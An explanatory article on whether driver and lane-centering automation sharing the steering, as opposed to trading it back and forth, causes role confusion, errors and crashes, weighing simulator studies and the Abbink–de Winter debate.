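# Role confusion when driver and automation share control of a car: does it cause mistakes and crashes?

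## What are shared control and role confusion?

In shared control of a car, the driver and the automation perform the same task, usually steering, at the same time. The driver and a motor both turn the wheel, and the car follows their combined input. Mild forms are already on sale as lane-keeping and lane-centering assistance. Researchers disagree about how shared control affects the driver. Critics argue that a driver who has only part of the steering can lose track of who is in charge, and may then do nothing, fight the system or misjudge its next move. Defenders argue that a driver who constantly feels the automation through the wheel understands it better than one who occasionally takes over from it.

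Suppose a woman is driving in the left lane of a motorway with cruise control holding her speed. Lane centering, a function that steers the car along the middle of its lane, is also on. A truck ahead in the right lane has its left tyres on the lane line. She wants more room, so she turns the wheel a little to move left within her lane. The steering motor pushes the wheel back towards the middle of the lane, and so towards the truck. She holds the wheel where she wants it, passes the truck and relaxes her grip, and the car drifts back to the centre.

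Nothing went wrong, but for a few seconds she and the car were both steering. She might have wondered whether the push meant only that she was off centre or that a sensor had detected something on her left. She might also have wondered what the car would have done about the truck if she had let go. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey that showed car owners nearly the same scene on video, with a pickup and a loaded trailer in place of the truck. IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Some cars keep lane centering on while the driver steers within the lane, a design known as cooperative steering. Others turn it off as soon as the driver steers.

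### Sharing and trading

The terms for this difference come from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how a computer could help a person on the surface operate a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms. In its terms, a human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. The woman beside the truck shared control of the steering with her car. They would have traded control if lane centering had switched off when she first touched the wheel and stayed off until she pressed a button.

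The mechanical difference between shared and traded control can be small. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes one steering system programmed both ways in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. In the shared version, the driver's torque (twisting force) and the automation's torque acted on the wheel together throughout. In the traded version, any driver torque above 0.2 newton metres, roughly what a 100-gram weight hung from the rim would exert, cut the automation's torque to zero. The automation's torque returned gradually once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. Drivers could change the car's path by turning the wheel in either version, but the automation kept steering while they did so only in the shared version.

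Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found that people were using "shared control" for too many things and proposed a narrower definition with three conditions. First, human and machine must act on the task at the same time, which rules out traded control. Second, both must take part in the cycle of perceiving and acting, which rules out a lane-departure warning because it leaves all the acting to the driver. Third, either must be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances. This rules out electronic stability control, which corrects a skid in ways and at speeds that no driver could match. It also rules out some military aircraft, which are so unstable that the pilot cannot fly them if the computer stops.

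Definitions of shared control differ on whether the human and the computer must work on the "same task". Abbink and colleagues quote the 1978 report in a looser wording, in which sharing means that "both human and computer are active at the same time". A driver who steers while cruise control holds the speed is sharing control under that wording, but under the stricter one the two are dividing the work, because each has a separate task. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) reports that one researcher did count such a division as a kind of sharing, but that the field has mostly not followed him. The stricter wording suits the question of role confusion better, because when the driver does all the steering, there is no second steering role to confuse with hers.

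"Shared" and "traded" therefore also describe tasks, and one car can mix them. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of a driver who has guiding forces on the steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead. This driver shares steering with the automation but trades control of speed. If the cruise control were replaced with an accelerator pedal that presses back against the foot when the gap closes, both tasks would be shared. The woman in the left lane had the mixed arrangement, so she had to remember two rules. She could push against the wheel without ending the steering assistance, but tapping the brake would normally have ended the cruise control.

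Papers still use the term "shared control" inconsistently. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) treats switching between driver and automation as one kind of shared control and blending the two as the other. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) at one point swaps the two 1978 definitions. Readers therefore need to know what the driver and automation each did in a study to interpret its results about "shared control".

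### Authority comes in degrees, responsibility does not

Control authority is how strongly one party's input determines what the car does. Engineers often write it as a share between 0 and 1. For example, in a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, a computer sets the angle of the front wheels. If the driver's input corresponds to 10 degrees to the left, the automation's to 2 degrees to the left, and the automation's share is a quarter, the computer adds three quarters of 10 to a quarter of 2 and turns the wheels 8 degrees to the left. When the automation's share is 0, the driver has full control of the steering, and when it is 1, her input has no effect.

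Designers call this input-mixing, because the blending happens after the driver's input has left the wheel, and she may not feel it. In haptic shared control, the steering wheel stays mechanically connected to the front wheels, and the automation applies its forces to the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so she can feel and resist them. Marcano and colleagues distinguish the two by who has final authority. With the mechanical connection, the driver can override the automation, meaning that her input prevails, if she pushes hard enough. Without it, the software determines whether she can override, and a designer can give the automation final authority.

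Percentages of control do not literally apply to a conventional steering column, because the driver and the motor both apply torque to the same shaft. Authority there depends on how hard the motor pushes compared with how hard the driver is able and willing to push back. *Assisted Driving* (2026), the test protocol of the European car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP, includes a way to measure this, using a manoeuvre like the one a driver makes to dodge a pothole within the lane. The laboratory compares the peak torque that the manoeuvre takes with lane centering on and with it off.

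The share of control can also change during a drive. A lane-centering system commonly pushes harder the further the car is from its intended path. Experimental systems also adjust the share based on the driver's state, or on the time left before the car would cross the lane line or hit something. Critics have these changes in mind. For the woman beside the truck, the wheel became stiffer than it had been a minute before, even though she hadn't pressed a button.

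The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into numbered levels, which differ in what the driver is responsible for. A Level 0 car may warn the driver or intervene briefly. A Level 1 car steers or controls speed. A Level 2 car does both, but the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible for the driving. Level 2 is partial automation, and it includes nearly every car with lane centering that drivers can buy today. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may attend to something else until the car signals the driver to take over.

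The automation levels don't specify whether steering is shared or traded, and a Level 2 car can do either. In both cases, the driver is responsible for the result. Euro NCAP writes that the driver "retains full responsibility and shares control with the vehicle". A driver who feels the car doing, say, two thirds of the steering has to remember that she is still fully responsible.

### Four different troubles

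Writers on driving automation often fail to distinguish four problems that can arise between driver and car, partly because the problems can occur together. Each can also occur alone, and they have different remedies.

Role confusion is a driver's uncertainty or false belief about which driving tasks are theirs and which are the automation's. Suppose a truck begins to drift into a driver's lane. She sees it and knows that lane centering is on, so she waits for the car to move away. But her car's lane centering only follows the lane markings. She knows the system is on but wrongly believes that avoiding the truck is its job. A driver can also make the opposite mistake, by taking on a task that the automation is already handling and disrupting it.

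Mode confusion is a false belief about which state the automation is in. *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late because she wrongly believes that the system keeping distance to the car ahead is active. She may understand how she and the system divide the driving when it is on, but not realise that it is off.

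In a steering conflict, the driver and the automation physically apply opposing torques to the wheel. George and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the two torques pointed in opposite directions and exceeded a threshold. Such a conflict can happen without the driver being confused. de Winter and colleagues describe a test-track study in which the automation steered the car close to a parked car. Drivers under haptic shared control knew what they wanted to do and corrected the path without switching the system off, but they felt the wheel push against them. They preferred this to traded control, in which they had to take over completely to correct the path.

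Finally, inattention is a failure to watch. A driver who reads a message while the car follows its lane may know exactly what the system does, that it is on, and that she is legally responsible, yet still fail to see a truck ahead. Partial automation makes this more likely because it turns driving into monitoring. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, by Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, calls humans "notoriously inefficient" at monitoring for long periods. Telling such a driver more clearly who is in charge would not help much, since she already knows.

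"Role confusion" is not a standardised term. Mode confusion has a longer history, which includes accidents in aviation and industry, and some authors use the term to cover roles as well. SWOV, for example, describes mode awareness as knowing what state the vehicle is in, then explains this as knowing which party is responsible for a given part of the driving. By that definition, the woman who waited for her car to avoid the truck had mode confusion, although she was right that the system was on. A study that reports mode confusion may therefore have measured beliefs about roles, and one that reports role confusion may have measured beliefs about modes. Readers can tell which only from the questions drivers were asked.

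### The claim as a chain

The critics' claim is causal, and one can set it out as a chain with four links:

> graded authority → uncertainty about roles → a wrong or late action → a crash

"Uncertainty" here means both doubt and false belief. A driver in doubt may slow down and grip the wheel, but a driver with a false belief feels no doubt to prompt that caution. Drivers might also be very confused about who does what and still turn the wheel in time, so each step from confusion to mistake to crash needs its own kind of evidence.

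To show graded authority, one has to establish that the driver and the automation were both steering at the moment in question. This requires a record of the steering torques or a test of how that model of car responds when somebody turns the wheel, because the system's name is not enough evidence.

To show that drivers are confused, researchers need to compare what drivers believe the system is doing with what it is actually doing. Asking drivers whether they felt unsure will miss everyone who was confidently wrong. In a simulator, researchers can freeze the scene and ask drivers what they think the system is doing, a method they already use to find out what drivers have noticed on the road. Traded control can also confuse people, so critics of shared control need to show that it confuses them more when both use the same steering algorithm. De Winter and colleagues insist on using the same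 algorithm, and in 2022 they could find only a few studies that had compared shared and traded control at all.

The next step is to show that uncertainty leads to a wrong or late action, which requires measuring belief and behaviour in the same people. George and colleagues' experiment illustrates the method. In every automated trial, the simulated car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. They timed each driver's response from the start of the manoeuvre, recorded how close the car came to a collision, and afterwards asked the driver to rate, among other things, how well they had understood the car. A slow response alone would not show confusion, because inattention also slows people down. Evidence that confusion matters would have to show that confused drivers respond more slowly than others, even when they are looking at the road.

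The link between role confusion and crashes is the hardest to establish. Simulator studies can show that a given error leads to a collision in a staged emergency, but not how often such emergencies arise on real roads or how often drivers make the error without crashing. Crash investigators can often determine whether the automation was on and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals, but they have to infer what the driver believed, sometimes after the driver has died. Even a well-documented case doesn't establish whether shared control causes more crashes than it prevents. That would require comparing crash rates per distance driven for cars that share the steering with the driver, cars that trade it back and forth, and cars that leave it to the driver, on similar roads and with similar drivers. In 2022 de Winter and colleagues, who had argued both sides of the question in front of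 their students for ten years, conceded that their arguments still rested mainly on simulator studies.

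## How could sharing the steering leave a driver unsure who is in charge?

Whether graded authority could leave a driver unsure of her role depends on what she feels the automation doing through the wheel and what she might wrongly conclude from it.

### The guidance law

A lane-centering system continually calculates the wheel angle that would keep the car on its intended path. In haptic shared control, a motor then turns the wheel towards that angle. The simplest designs make the motor act like a spring between the wheel's actual angle and the desired one, an idea that Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, trace to the engineers Griffiths and Gillespie. The further the driver holds the wheel from the desired angle, the harder the motor pushes back:

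> automation torque = stiffness × (desired wheel angle − actual wheel angle)

The stiffness in this formula is the level of haptic authority. Abbink and colleagues introduced the term for how forcefully the automation acts on the wheel. Zwaan's (2018) Delft master's thesis, *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, defines it as the stiffness around the desired angle. At zero stiffness, the driver steers alone. As the stiffness rises, she finds it harder to hold the wheel away from the desired angle, until the automation is in effect steering by itself.

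Suppose the stiffness is 0.1 newton metres per degree and the road is straight, so the desired angle is zero. If the driver holds the wheel 1 degree to the left, the motor pushes back with 0.1 newton metres, about what a 50-gram weight hung from the rim would exert. At 10 degrees, it pushes back with 1 newton metre, equivalent to half a kilogram. I chose 0.1 to keep the arithmetic easy, but it is high for an experiment. Zwaan's simulator used between 0.0085 and 0.0255 newton metres per degree, and he set the upper limit there because drivers in a pilot study complained about anything stiffer. At that limit, a 10-degree difference produces about a quarter of a newton metre.

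The driver's arms also act somewhat like a spring, which she can stiffen by tensing her muscles. If she and the automation are steering towards different angles, the wheel settles between the two, closer to the stiffer side's angle. Suppose she is aiming for 10 degrees left, the automation is aiming straight ahead, and each side has a stiffness of 0.1 newton metres per degree. Ignoring the wheel's own tendency to return to centre, it settles at 5 degrees left, with each side applying 0.5 newton metres. If the automation's stiffness doubles, the wheel moves back to about 3.3 degrees. If the driver then doubles hers, the wheel returns to 5 degrees, but each side now applies 1 newton metre. In Zwaan's computer simulation, a simulated driver who stiffened her arms also recovered her path, and the opposing torques grew. The driver's share of the steering therefore depends partly on how tensely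 she holds the wheel, and it can change even when the automation's settings do not.

Suppose the driver holds the wheel at exactly the desired angle. The difference is zero, so the torque is zero at any stiffness, and the wheel feels as it would with the system off. Real drivers wander a little around the desired angle and feel small forces, but the more closely their steering matches the automation's, the weaker those forces are.

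Some controllers are an exception because they add a torque that does not depend on the difference in angle. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, built one that helps to turn the wheel through a curve even when the car is on its path. In curves, their drivers needed only a little over a third of the torque they used when steering manually, a difference they could probably feel. On a straight road, this extra torque also falls to about zero, so the wheel feels much the same whether the system is on or off.

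### Forces too small to feel

The best-known argument that haptic shared control itself causes confusion rests on this property of the guidance law. In the debate that de Winter and colleagues published, Abbink defends haptic shared control, and de Winter objects that drivers may at times feel nothing from the automation. The force can be too weak to feel when the driver follows the intended path closely or holds the wheel loosely. The same can happen with an accelerator pedal that pushes back, when the driver lifts their foot to coast towards a traffic light. The driver then cannot tell from the forces alone whether the system is on, which de Winter describes as "risking mode confusion".

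He also cites Volvo's Pilot Assist, which he counts as haptic shared control. It needs status lights to show that it is on and warnings to keep the driver's hands on the wheel. He implies that it would need neither if drivers could tell enough from the forces they feel. He adds that these lights and warnings contribute to a higher workload than in manual driving.

The wheel's ordinary resistance could also make small forces hard to feel. In the simulator Scholtens and colleagues used, the wheel by itself resisted a 20-degree turn with about 1.5 newton metres of torque. A driver in a bend would have to notice another 0.1 newton metres.

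A driver who cannot feel whether the system is on can make two opposite mistakes. If she thinks it is off when it is on, she may steer around a pothole and be startled when the wheel pushes back. If she thinks it is on when it is off, she may relax her grip or look down, expecting the system to steer. The second mistake is more dangerous. In Scholtens's experiment, the car was 1.8 metres wide and travelled at 24 metres per second (86 kilometres per hour) in a lane 3.6 metres wide. If that car is in the middle of the lane but pointing 1 degree away from the lane's direction when the driver stops steering, it reaches the lane line in a little over two seconds.

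If de Winter is right, haptic shared control violates an axiom that its supporters proposed. Abbink and colleagues wrote in 2018 that human and machine should each directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting to see how the vehicle moves, but a driver can't perceive a force that is too small to feel. The forces vanish only while the driver is steering well, and a false belief about the system does no harm until she stops steering, but that belief may cause her to stop.

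This mechanism is inferred. The forces shrink under the guidance law, but de Winter does not give the smallest torque that drivers can feel or cite any experiment in which drivers misjudged whether haptic guidance was on. Researchers could test the mechanism by switching the guidance off without warning on a straight road, then freezing the scene and asking drivers whether it is on.

### Opposing intentions

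A driver who feels a force on the wheel still has to work out what it means. If she starts to change lanes to the left while the automation is set to stay in the current lane, the motor pushes the wheel to the right, and the push grows as her steering angle moves further from the automation's. De Winter also describes the reverse case, where the automation begins to overtake a slower vehicle and the driver wants to stay in her lane.

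The driver can feel how hard and in which direction the automation is pushing, but not why. She would feel the same torque whether it had detected a car in the left lane or simply hadn't planned a lane change. If she mistakes a warning about a car for routine lane centering, she may override it and steer into the car. If she mistakes lane centering for a warning, she may abandon a safe lane change halfway. She may also push so hard against the resistance that she overshoots when it stops. Designers can try to predict what the driver wants and move the automation's intended path to match, but de Winter argues that these predictions will never be perfect, so some conflicts are inevitable.

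Steering conflicts can arise even without a lane change, merely because the driver and the automation take a bend along slightly different lines. Scholtens and colleagues counted conflicts as sixteen people drove through a series of curves in a simulator with two different controllers. The older controller steered for the centre of the lane a short distance ahead. The new one followed a path modelled on how the same sixteen people drove on average, and added the torque for curves described above. With the older controller, drivers worked harder in right-hand curves than they did with no assistance. Conflicts were 2.3 times less frequent with the new one, which suggests that designers can remove many of them by choosing a path closer to the one people drive. However, drivers did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying.

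It is less clear that conflict confuses drivers. The 24 drivers in George and colleagues' experiment felt less understood by the car in trials with more conflict. But there was no reliable link between conflict and how well they said they understood the car, and that rating is much closer to a measure of role confusion.

The same drivers' written comments are more mixed. One said that torque that was too strong made the car harder to understand, and another said this of unnecessary jerks of the wheel, but two said that gentle torque helped them see what the car was about to do. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibration cues for drivers, describes a lane-change experiment by Tsoi and colleagues (2010) that also counts against the critics. Haptic shared control increased the torque at the start of the lane change, but the drivers said they felt comfortable and in control. Researchers have therefore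 measured the conflict, but they have only inferred that it might confuse drivers, and there is some evidence against this. However, a driver who confidently misread the push would have given the same answers.

Opposing intentions cause a different problem when software blends the two steering commands instead of applying forces to the wheel. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead. The driver steers 10 degrees left to pass it, and the automation steers 10 degrees right, which would be equally safe. If the software weights the two commands equally, the blended command is zero and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that blending can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one whenever there is more than one reasonable path. Even without a collision, he writes, the operator may experience "autonomy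 surprise", which he likens to mode confusion with aircraft autopilots.

If a driver turns the wheel and the car goes straight on, she has to decide at once whether to turn it further or give way. Abbink and colleagues argued in a 2011 paper that she would find this difficult because she cannot tell what the automation is contributing. Trautman's case rests on theory and thought experiments about robots and cars, so it shows what blending the driver's and the automation's steering can do to a vehicle's path, but how drivers would react is an inference.

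### An override that stops only one function

In some cars, the woman passing a truck would have suspended lane centering by pushing on the wheel, but the cruise control would have kept running. A driver can easily take the running cruise control as a sign that the whole system is still working.

A driver can again make two mistakes, each by wrongly assuming that what is true of one function is also true of the other. If she thinks lane centering is still on after her override, she may let go of the wheel, and the car will drift out of its lane at full speed. If she thinks her override turned off both functions, she may be unprepared when the car ahead moves away and adaptive cruise control speeds up her car.

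The driver also has to know whether the suspended function will come back by itself. Some systems resume steering automatically, as the traded version in George and colleagues' experiment did, while others wait for the driver to press a button. A driver who is used to automatic resumption may wait in vain for a system that needs the button. Four of the 24 drivers in that experiment said the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers reduced their sense of control.

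The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. De Winter and colleagues cite several studies to support the point that drivers can have trouble understanding which of a car's subsystems are active, such as lane keeping, emergency braking or traffic-light detection. This supports the general idea that people lose track when functions switch on and off separately, but it does not isolate the effect of a partial override. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, an article by researchers who favour haptic shared control, mentions a related belief that assistance which cuts out when the driver overrides it leads to misuse and disengagement, but presents this only as an assumption. Crash investigators would need to determine whether drivers have crashed because of a partial override.

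This mechanism is also a weak argument against shared control itself. If steering assistance stays on while the driver pushes against it, it cannot drop out unnoticed at that moment. The confusion arises when control of one task passes between the driver and the car while another task stays automated, or when the same pedal or wheel movement ends some functions but not others.

### Authority that changes without a clear boundary

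The stiffness described so far was constant, but Zwaan's system increased it as the car got closer to crossing the lane line, up to three times its lowest value.

Such changes make a push harder to interpret. The torque a driver feels is the product of the stiffness and the difference in angle, and she knows neither. In Zwaan's range, a push of about a quarter of a newton metre could mean that she is 10 degrees from the desired angle with the stiffness at its highest, or 30 degrees away with the stiffness at its lowest. To tell the two apart, she would have to move the wheel and notice how quickly the resistance builds, which few drivers would think of doing in traffic.

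The driver's likely mistake is to steer with the wrong amount of force. Suppose she has learned that an extra 0.1 newton metres is enough to move around a cyclist. That torque holds the wheel about 12 degrees from the automation's target angle at Zwaan's lowest stiffness, but only about 4 degrees from it at his highest. If the wheel has stiffened, her usual force will not move the car over far enough. If she is used to a stiff wheel and it softens, she will swerve too far. She would feel the error and could correct it, so the danger is mainly when she has no time to do so.

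Research on mode errors offers some indirect support. A mode error is an action that would be right in one state of a machine but is wrong in its current state. de Winter and colleagues cite work by Sarter and Woods (1995), who found such errors more likely when a machine has many modes and when events in the environment can change the mode automatically. Variable steering stiffness can also change automatically in response to events, though over a continuous range rather than between separate modes. Applying these findings to a steering wheel is an extrapolation, because a gradual change of stiffness gives the driver a continuous physical cue that a mode change on an autopilot panel does not.

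A sharp boundary is not necessarily clearer. Zwaan describes an earlier experiment by Petermeijer with a controller that did nothing while the car was near the middle of the road and switched on when it strayed beyond a limit. Drivers disliked the controller because they found its actions hard to predict, and the steering tended to oscillate around the limit. The rule was simple, but drivers could not see where on the road it applied. Abbink and colleagues prefer smooth changes for similar reasons, and say in the same 2011 paper that when authority varies, the operator needs continuous information about its current level. Drivers' dislike of on-off authority has been measured, but the idea that gradual changes leave them mistaken about their role is an inference.

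### A weaker sense of causing the car's movement

The remaining mechanism involves the driver's sense of agency, which is psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. According to one influential theory, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares it with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the result. A driver should therefore feel less agency when she turns the wheel and the car doesn't move as she expected. But in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review of this research, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) argue that goals can matter more than exact predictions, and that a driver can keep her sense of agency as long as the car does what she intends.

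Experiments have measured a loss of agency in assisted driving. In a 2018 simulator study by Yun and colleagues, described in the review, the automation intervened in the steering only when the car was leaving the road, yet drivers rated their agency significantly lower than when they drove manually. Wen and colleagues suggest that the drivers noticed the interventions and lowered their ratings because of them. They also warn that such ratings are easy to bias, because people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each a different score.

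A less direct measure avoids some of that bias. When people feel that they caused an event, they tend to perceive it as closer in time to their action. In an aircraft simulator, Berberian and colleagues (2012) asked people to estimate the time between pressing a button to change course and seeing that the change had succeeded. Their estimates grew longer as more of the procedure was automated, which suggests a weaker sense of having caused the result. This method needs a single action with a distinct, delayed effect, so it is hard to use with continuous steering.

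Help that matches the driver's intention can leave the driver still feeling in control. Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, put nineteen young men in a simulator where another car cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed down. In half of the 40 trials, the system began to brake a tenth of a second later, while drivers needed about 0.7 seconds to reach the pedal. Nobody told the drivers about the assistance. On average, they rated their control over the car's speed at more than 5 out of 7 with or without the assistance, and they rated their own driving as better with it.

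The team took this as good news, since assistance had improved driving without reducing the sense of agency. But it is also a warning about role confusion, because these drivers took credit for braking that the car had partly done. A driver who did the same on the road might overestimate her own reactions and follow other cars too closely. This riskier driving is an inference from the misplaced credit that the experiment measured. The experiment was also small, with its size chosen to detect a drop in agency as large as in the 2018 study, so it could have missed a smaller one.

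Car owners may make the same error even though, unlike these drivers, they know that they have assistance. In a simple computer game that Wen and colleagues describe in their 2019 review, players felt more in control when the program secretly ignored their wrong commands. Another research group repeated the experiment with players who knew about the help and found the same effect.

Research outside driving also suggests that felt control is a poor guide to actual control:

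- In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), two people jointly controlled one virtual body. When both were reaching for the same target, participants felt some agency even in trials where they had no control at all.
- In *ShareYourReality* (2024), which also used a shared virtual body, the sense of agency rose as a participant's share of control went from 25 to 50 per cent, then fell as it went from 50 to 75 per cent.
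- In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people felt less agency when a robot that they were guiding acted more autonomously, although they performed the task better.

Moving a virtual arm is very different from steering a car. But if people can feel more in control as their actual control decreases, a driver cannot use that feeling to judge how much of the steering she is doing.

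Agency is also related to responsibility, on which the drivers in George and colleagues' experiment disagreed. One said that the driver could intervene but the car could also complete the manoeuvre alone, and that this ambiguity weakened the feeling of responsibility. The same person felt less responsible when the shared system forced the wheel in a certain direction. Another had no difficulty describing the roles, as a supervisor under traded control and a driver under shared control. Overall, drivers rated their control higher when they shared the steering than when they traded it, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. The result fits the defenders' view that sharing makes a driver's role clearer. The first driver's comment is one of the few direct reports of role confusion in an experiment of this kind, and it comes from a single person.

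A weak sense of agency would lead a driver to intervene late. Wen and colleagues reason that people watch events more closely when they control them, so a driver who no longer feels that she is moving the car will monitor it less and react later. They cite an experiment in which drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled the speed themselves. However, they attribute the delay mainly to drivers not being physically ready to brake and needing time to switch tasks, either of which could slow a driver whose sense of agency was intact.

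## Why might sharing control make the roles clearer?

The cruise-control drivers who braked late in an emergency had given the speed entirely to the car. Engineers call this being "out of the loop", because the drivers had stopped doing the task and had to get back into it before they could act. David Abbink, who works on haptic shared control at Delft, blames such delays on trading control, where the driver and the car take turns, rather than on automation itself. When control is shared, a driver who keeps steering doesn't have to resume the task or remember whose turn it is.

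### The case against trading

In the debate that de Winter and colleagues published, de Winter first lists six problems that can arise when people supervise automation. They lose track of the road or the system's state, and their skills fade. They have too little to do and then, suddenly, too much. They take more risks because the system seems to protect them. Some trust it too much, and others find it so annoying that they switch it off. Abbink accepts the list but argues that all six problems come from the decision to trade control rather than share it. Designers have a choice, because the same software can either turn the wheel by itself or push on a wheel that the driver is holding.

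Airline pilots routinely trade control with autopilots, but Abbink argues that airlines select and train their pilots, put two in each cockpit and give them strict procedures, and that pilots generally have much more time to react than drivers do. Roads are also less orderly than airspace, so a car's automation will reach its limits more often. De Winter thinks this misreads aviation. He says airlines adopted automation because flying a precise long-haul route by hand is impractical and wastes fuel, whereas driving has major safety gains to make from automation because drivers' banal mistakes kill so many people. That is a reason to automate driving, but drivers would still generally have much less time than pilots to take back control.

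Abbink's argument most relevant to role confusion is about responsibility. In a Level 2 car with traded control, the driver watches while the car steers, but she is still responsible for the driving. Abbink cites an experiment by Beckers and colleagues (2022) in which people assigned blame for a crash that followed a sudden automation failure and that an alert driver could in principle have prevented. They blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the legislator. When a driver shares the steering, her physical role matches her legal one because she is doing the task she is responsible for. Abbink would accept traded control once carmakers took responsibility for what happens while the automation is on.

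### What the driver can learn from the wheel

Under traded control, the driver learns what the automation is doing only at intervals, when it gives a warning, changes a setting or switches off. With haptic shared control, she feels a force on the wheel whenever her steering differs from the automation's. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, describe the motorised wheel as a display of what the automatic controller is doing. The driver can read this display while she steers, and either go along with the force or override it.

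Suppose a driver enters a bend where the lane markings have worn away, and the automation keeps steering straight ahead. If she is sharing control, she feels the wheel resist, turns it anyway and learns that the automation works poorly with worn markings. If she has traded control and her hands are off the wheel, she may find out only when the car leaves its lane. Abbink expects many such small experiences to give drivers an accurate idea of what the automation can do. The automation can also use the driver's corrections to move its intended path closer to the one she prefers.

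The driver learns most from the wheel's pushes when she and the automation disagree, which is also when the system is most annoying. A controller that follows her usual line through bends, like the one Scholtens and colleagues built, should annoy her less. It should also make each push more informative, because if the wheel rarely pushes back in ordinary driving, a push is more likely to mean that something is wrong. This is a prediction, since their experiment did not test what drivers concluded from the pushes.

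### The horse and the rider

Supporters of shared control often compare it to riding a horse. In the NASA report *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) ask the reader to imagine a cyclist and a mounted policeman in a crowded park. The cyclist has to stop whenever he wants to look at his map. The policeman can look around freely because his horse avoids trees and people by itself, and he can feel what it is doing through the saddle and reins. If the horse is unsure where to go, it slows down and draws his attention back.

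The rider adjusts the division of control with the reins. He directs the horse closely on a tight rein and lets it choose its path on a loose one, though he still feels its movements and can shorten the reins at any time. Abbink and colleagues describe a flight simulator in which Goodrich and colleagues (2008) applied this idea. In the loose-rein mode, the control stick was stiff around the position the automation had calculated. It was softer in the tight-rein mode, so the pilot did most of the flying. Pilots could switch from the loose-rein mode to the tight-rein mode by keeping up a firm push on the stick. Because the pilot's own push caused the change of authority, it is harder to miss than a wheel stiffening by itself.

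De Winter objects that riding a horse is difficult and dangerous, and that the comparison doesn't explain how to build anything. Flemisch and colleagues had already conceded the first point, writing that horses need vigilance even in routine use and that riding takes substantial training. The second objection is too harsh, because they also suggested starting with a side stick that pushes back and letting the operator take the lead by gripping it more firmly. But they left open whether there should be a state in which human and machine contribute equally, a question that people worried about role confusion would want settled first. One alternative they raised was to make the control behave like a seesaw, so that an even split would be hard to hold.

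Horses can also dispute who is in charge. According to Flemisch and colleagues, a horse places its rider in a social order and may rank a rider who seems uncertain below itself. This affects whether the horse or the rider leads, especially in danger. Flemisch and colleagues do not propose giving cars this kind of temperament. But a rider knows her role partly because she and the horse have both been trained, while a car buyer may have had no training.

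Flemisch and colleagues wanted the operator to be able to look away for a while on a loose rein, as the policeman does in the comparison. But Abbink says that a driver who shares control cannot let go of the wheel and do something else.

Marcano and colleagues collect other comparisons from the literature, which differ in who is senior. One likens the automation to a flying instructor whose controls are linked to the student's, and another to a parent who holds a child's bicycle and steps in when the child wobbles. The human is the junior partner in the bicycle comparison, unlike in the horse comparison. From the whole set, they derive the principle that the vehicle should obey the driver unless the result would be unsafe. The driver's steering would then prevail only as long as the software assessed it as safe.

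### Four guidelines

Abbink and colleagues gave the last word to the driver. Their 2011 paper sets out four guidelines for automation that a person works with:

1. The person always remains in control, but can experience or start smooth shifts of authority.
2. She receives continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits are.
3. She interacts with it continuously.
4. She performs better, works less hard, or both.

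They argue that haptic shared control can meet all four. The designer keeps the motor's force below the most a person can exert, which guarantees the driver final authority. The forces provide the feedback and the interaction.

Lane changes show what a smooth shift in control might feel like. The simplest way to stop the wheel resisting a lane change is to switch the guidance off when the driver indicates. But drivers sometimes forget to indicate, and once the guidance is off, it stays off until they turn it on again. In the lane-change experiment by Tsoi and colleagues, the controller instead moved its target from one lane to the next, depending on the surroundings and how hard the driver pushed. To the driver, this felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and indicating reduced the resistance. She could feel the boundary between staying in her lane and moving to the next, and she crossed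 it by her own effort while the system stayed on.

The first guideline limits how well a system can meet the others. A stiff wheel helps a lot and makes the system's target obvious, but the driver may struggle to overpower it. Softening the wheel makes it easy to overrule, but it then does little to correct errors and its forces may be hard to feel. Griffiths and Gillespie recognised this conflict. Abbink and colleagues found that most designers had settled it by trial and error, and that no study with a fixed level of authority explained how its designers had chosen the forces.

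Abbink and colleagues acknowledged that the benefits measured so far were short-term, and that most were improvements over manual driving rather than over other ways of using automation. Studies also usually assumed that the automation was perfect. They expected that drivers who could feel the automation's actions would keep their skills and notice its errors more easily, but wrote that "this has not been proven yet".

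### How large are the gains?

In the published debate, Abbink concludes that when the driver and the automation share control, "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The evidence is a simulator experiment by Mulder and colleagues (2012), in which 42 people drove through curves. Guidance cut their peak deviation from the intended path by 11 per cent compared with driving alone, and they reversed the direction of the wheel 16 per cent less often. Drivers with guidance also did better than the same guidance with nobody holding the wheel.

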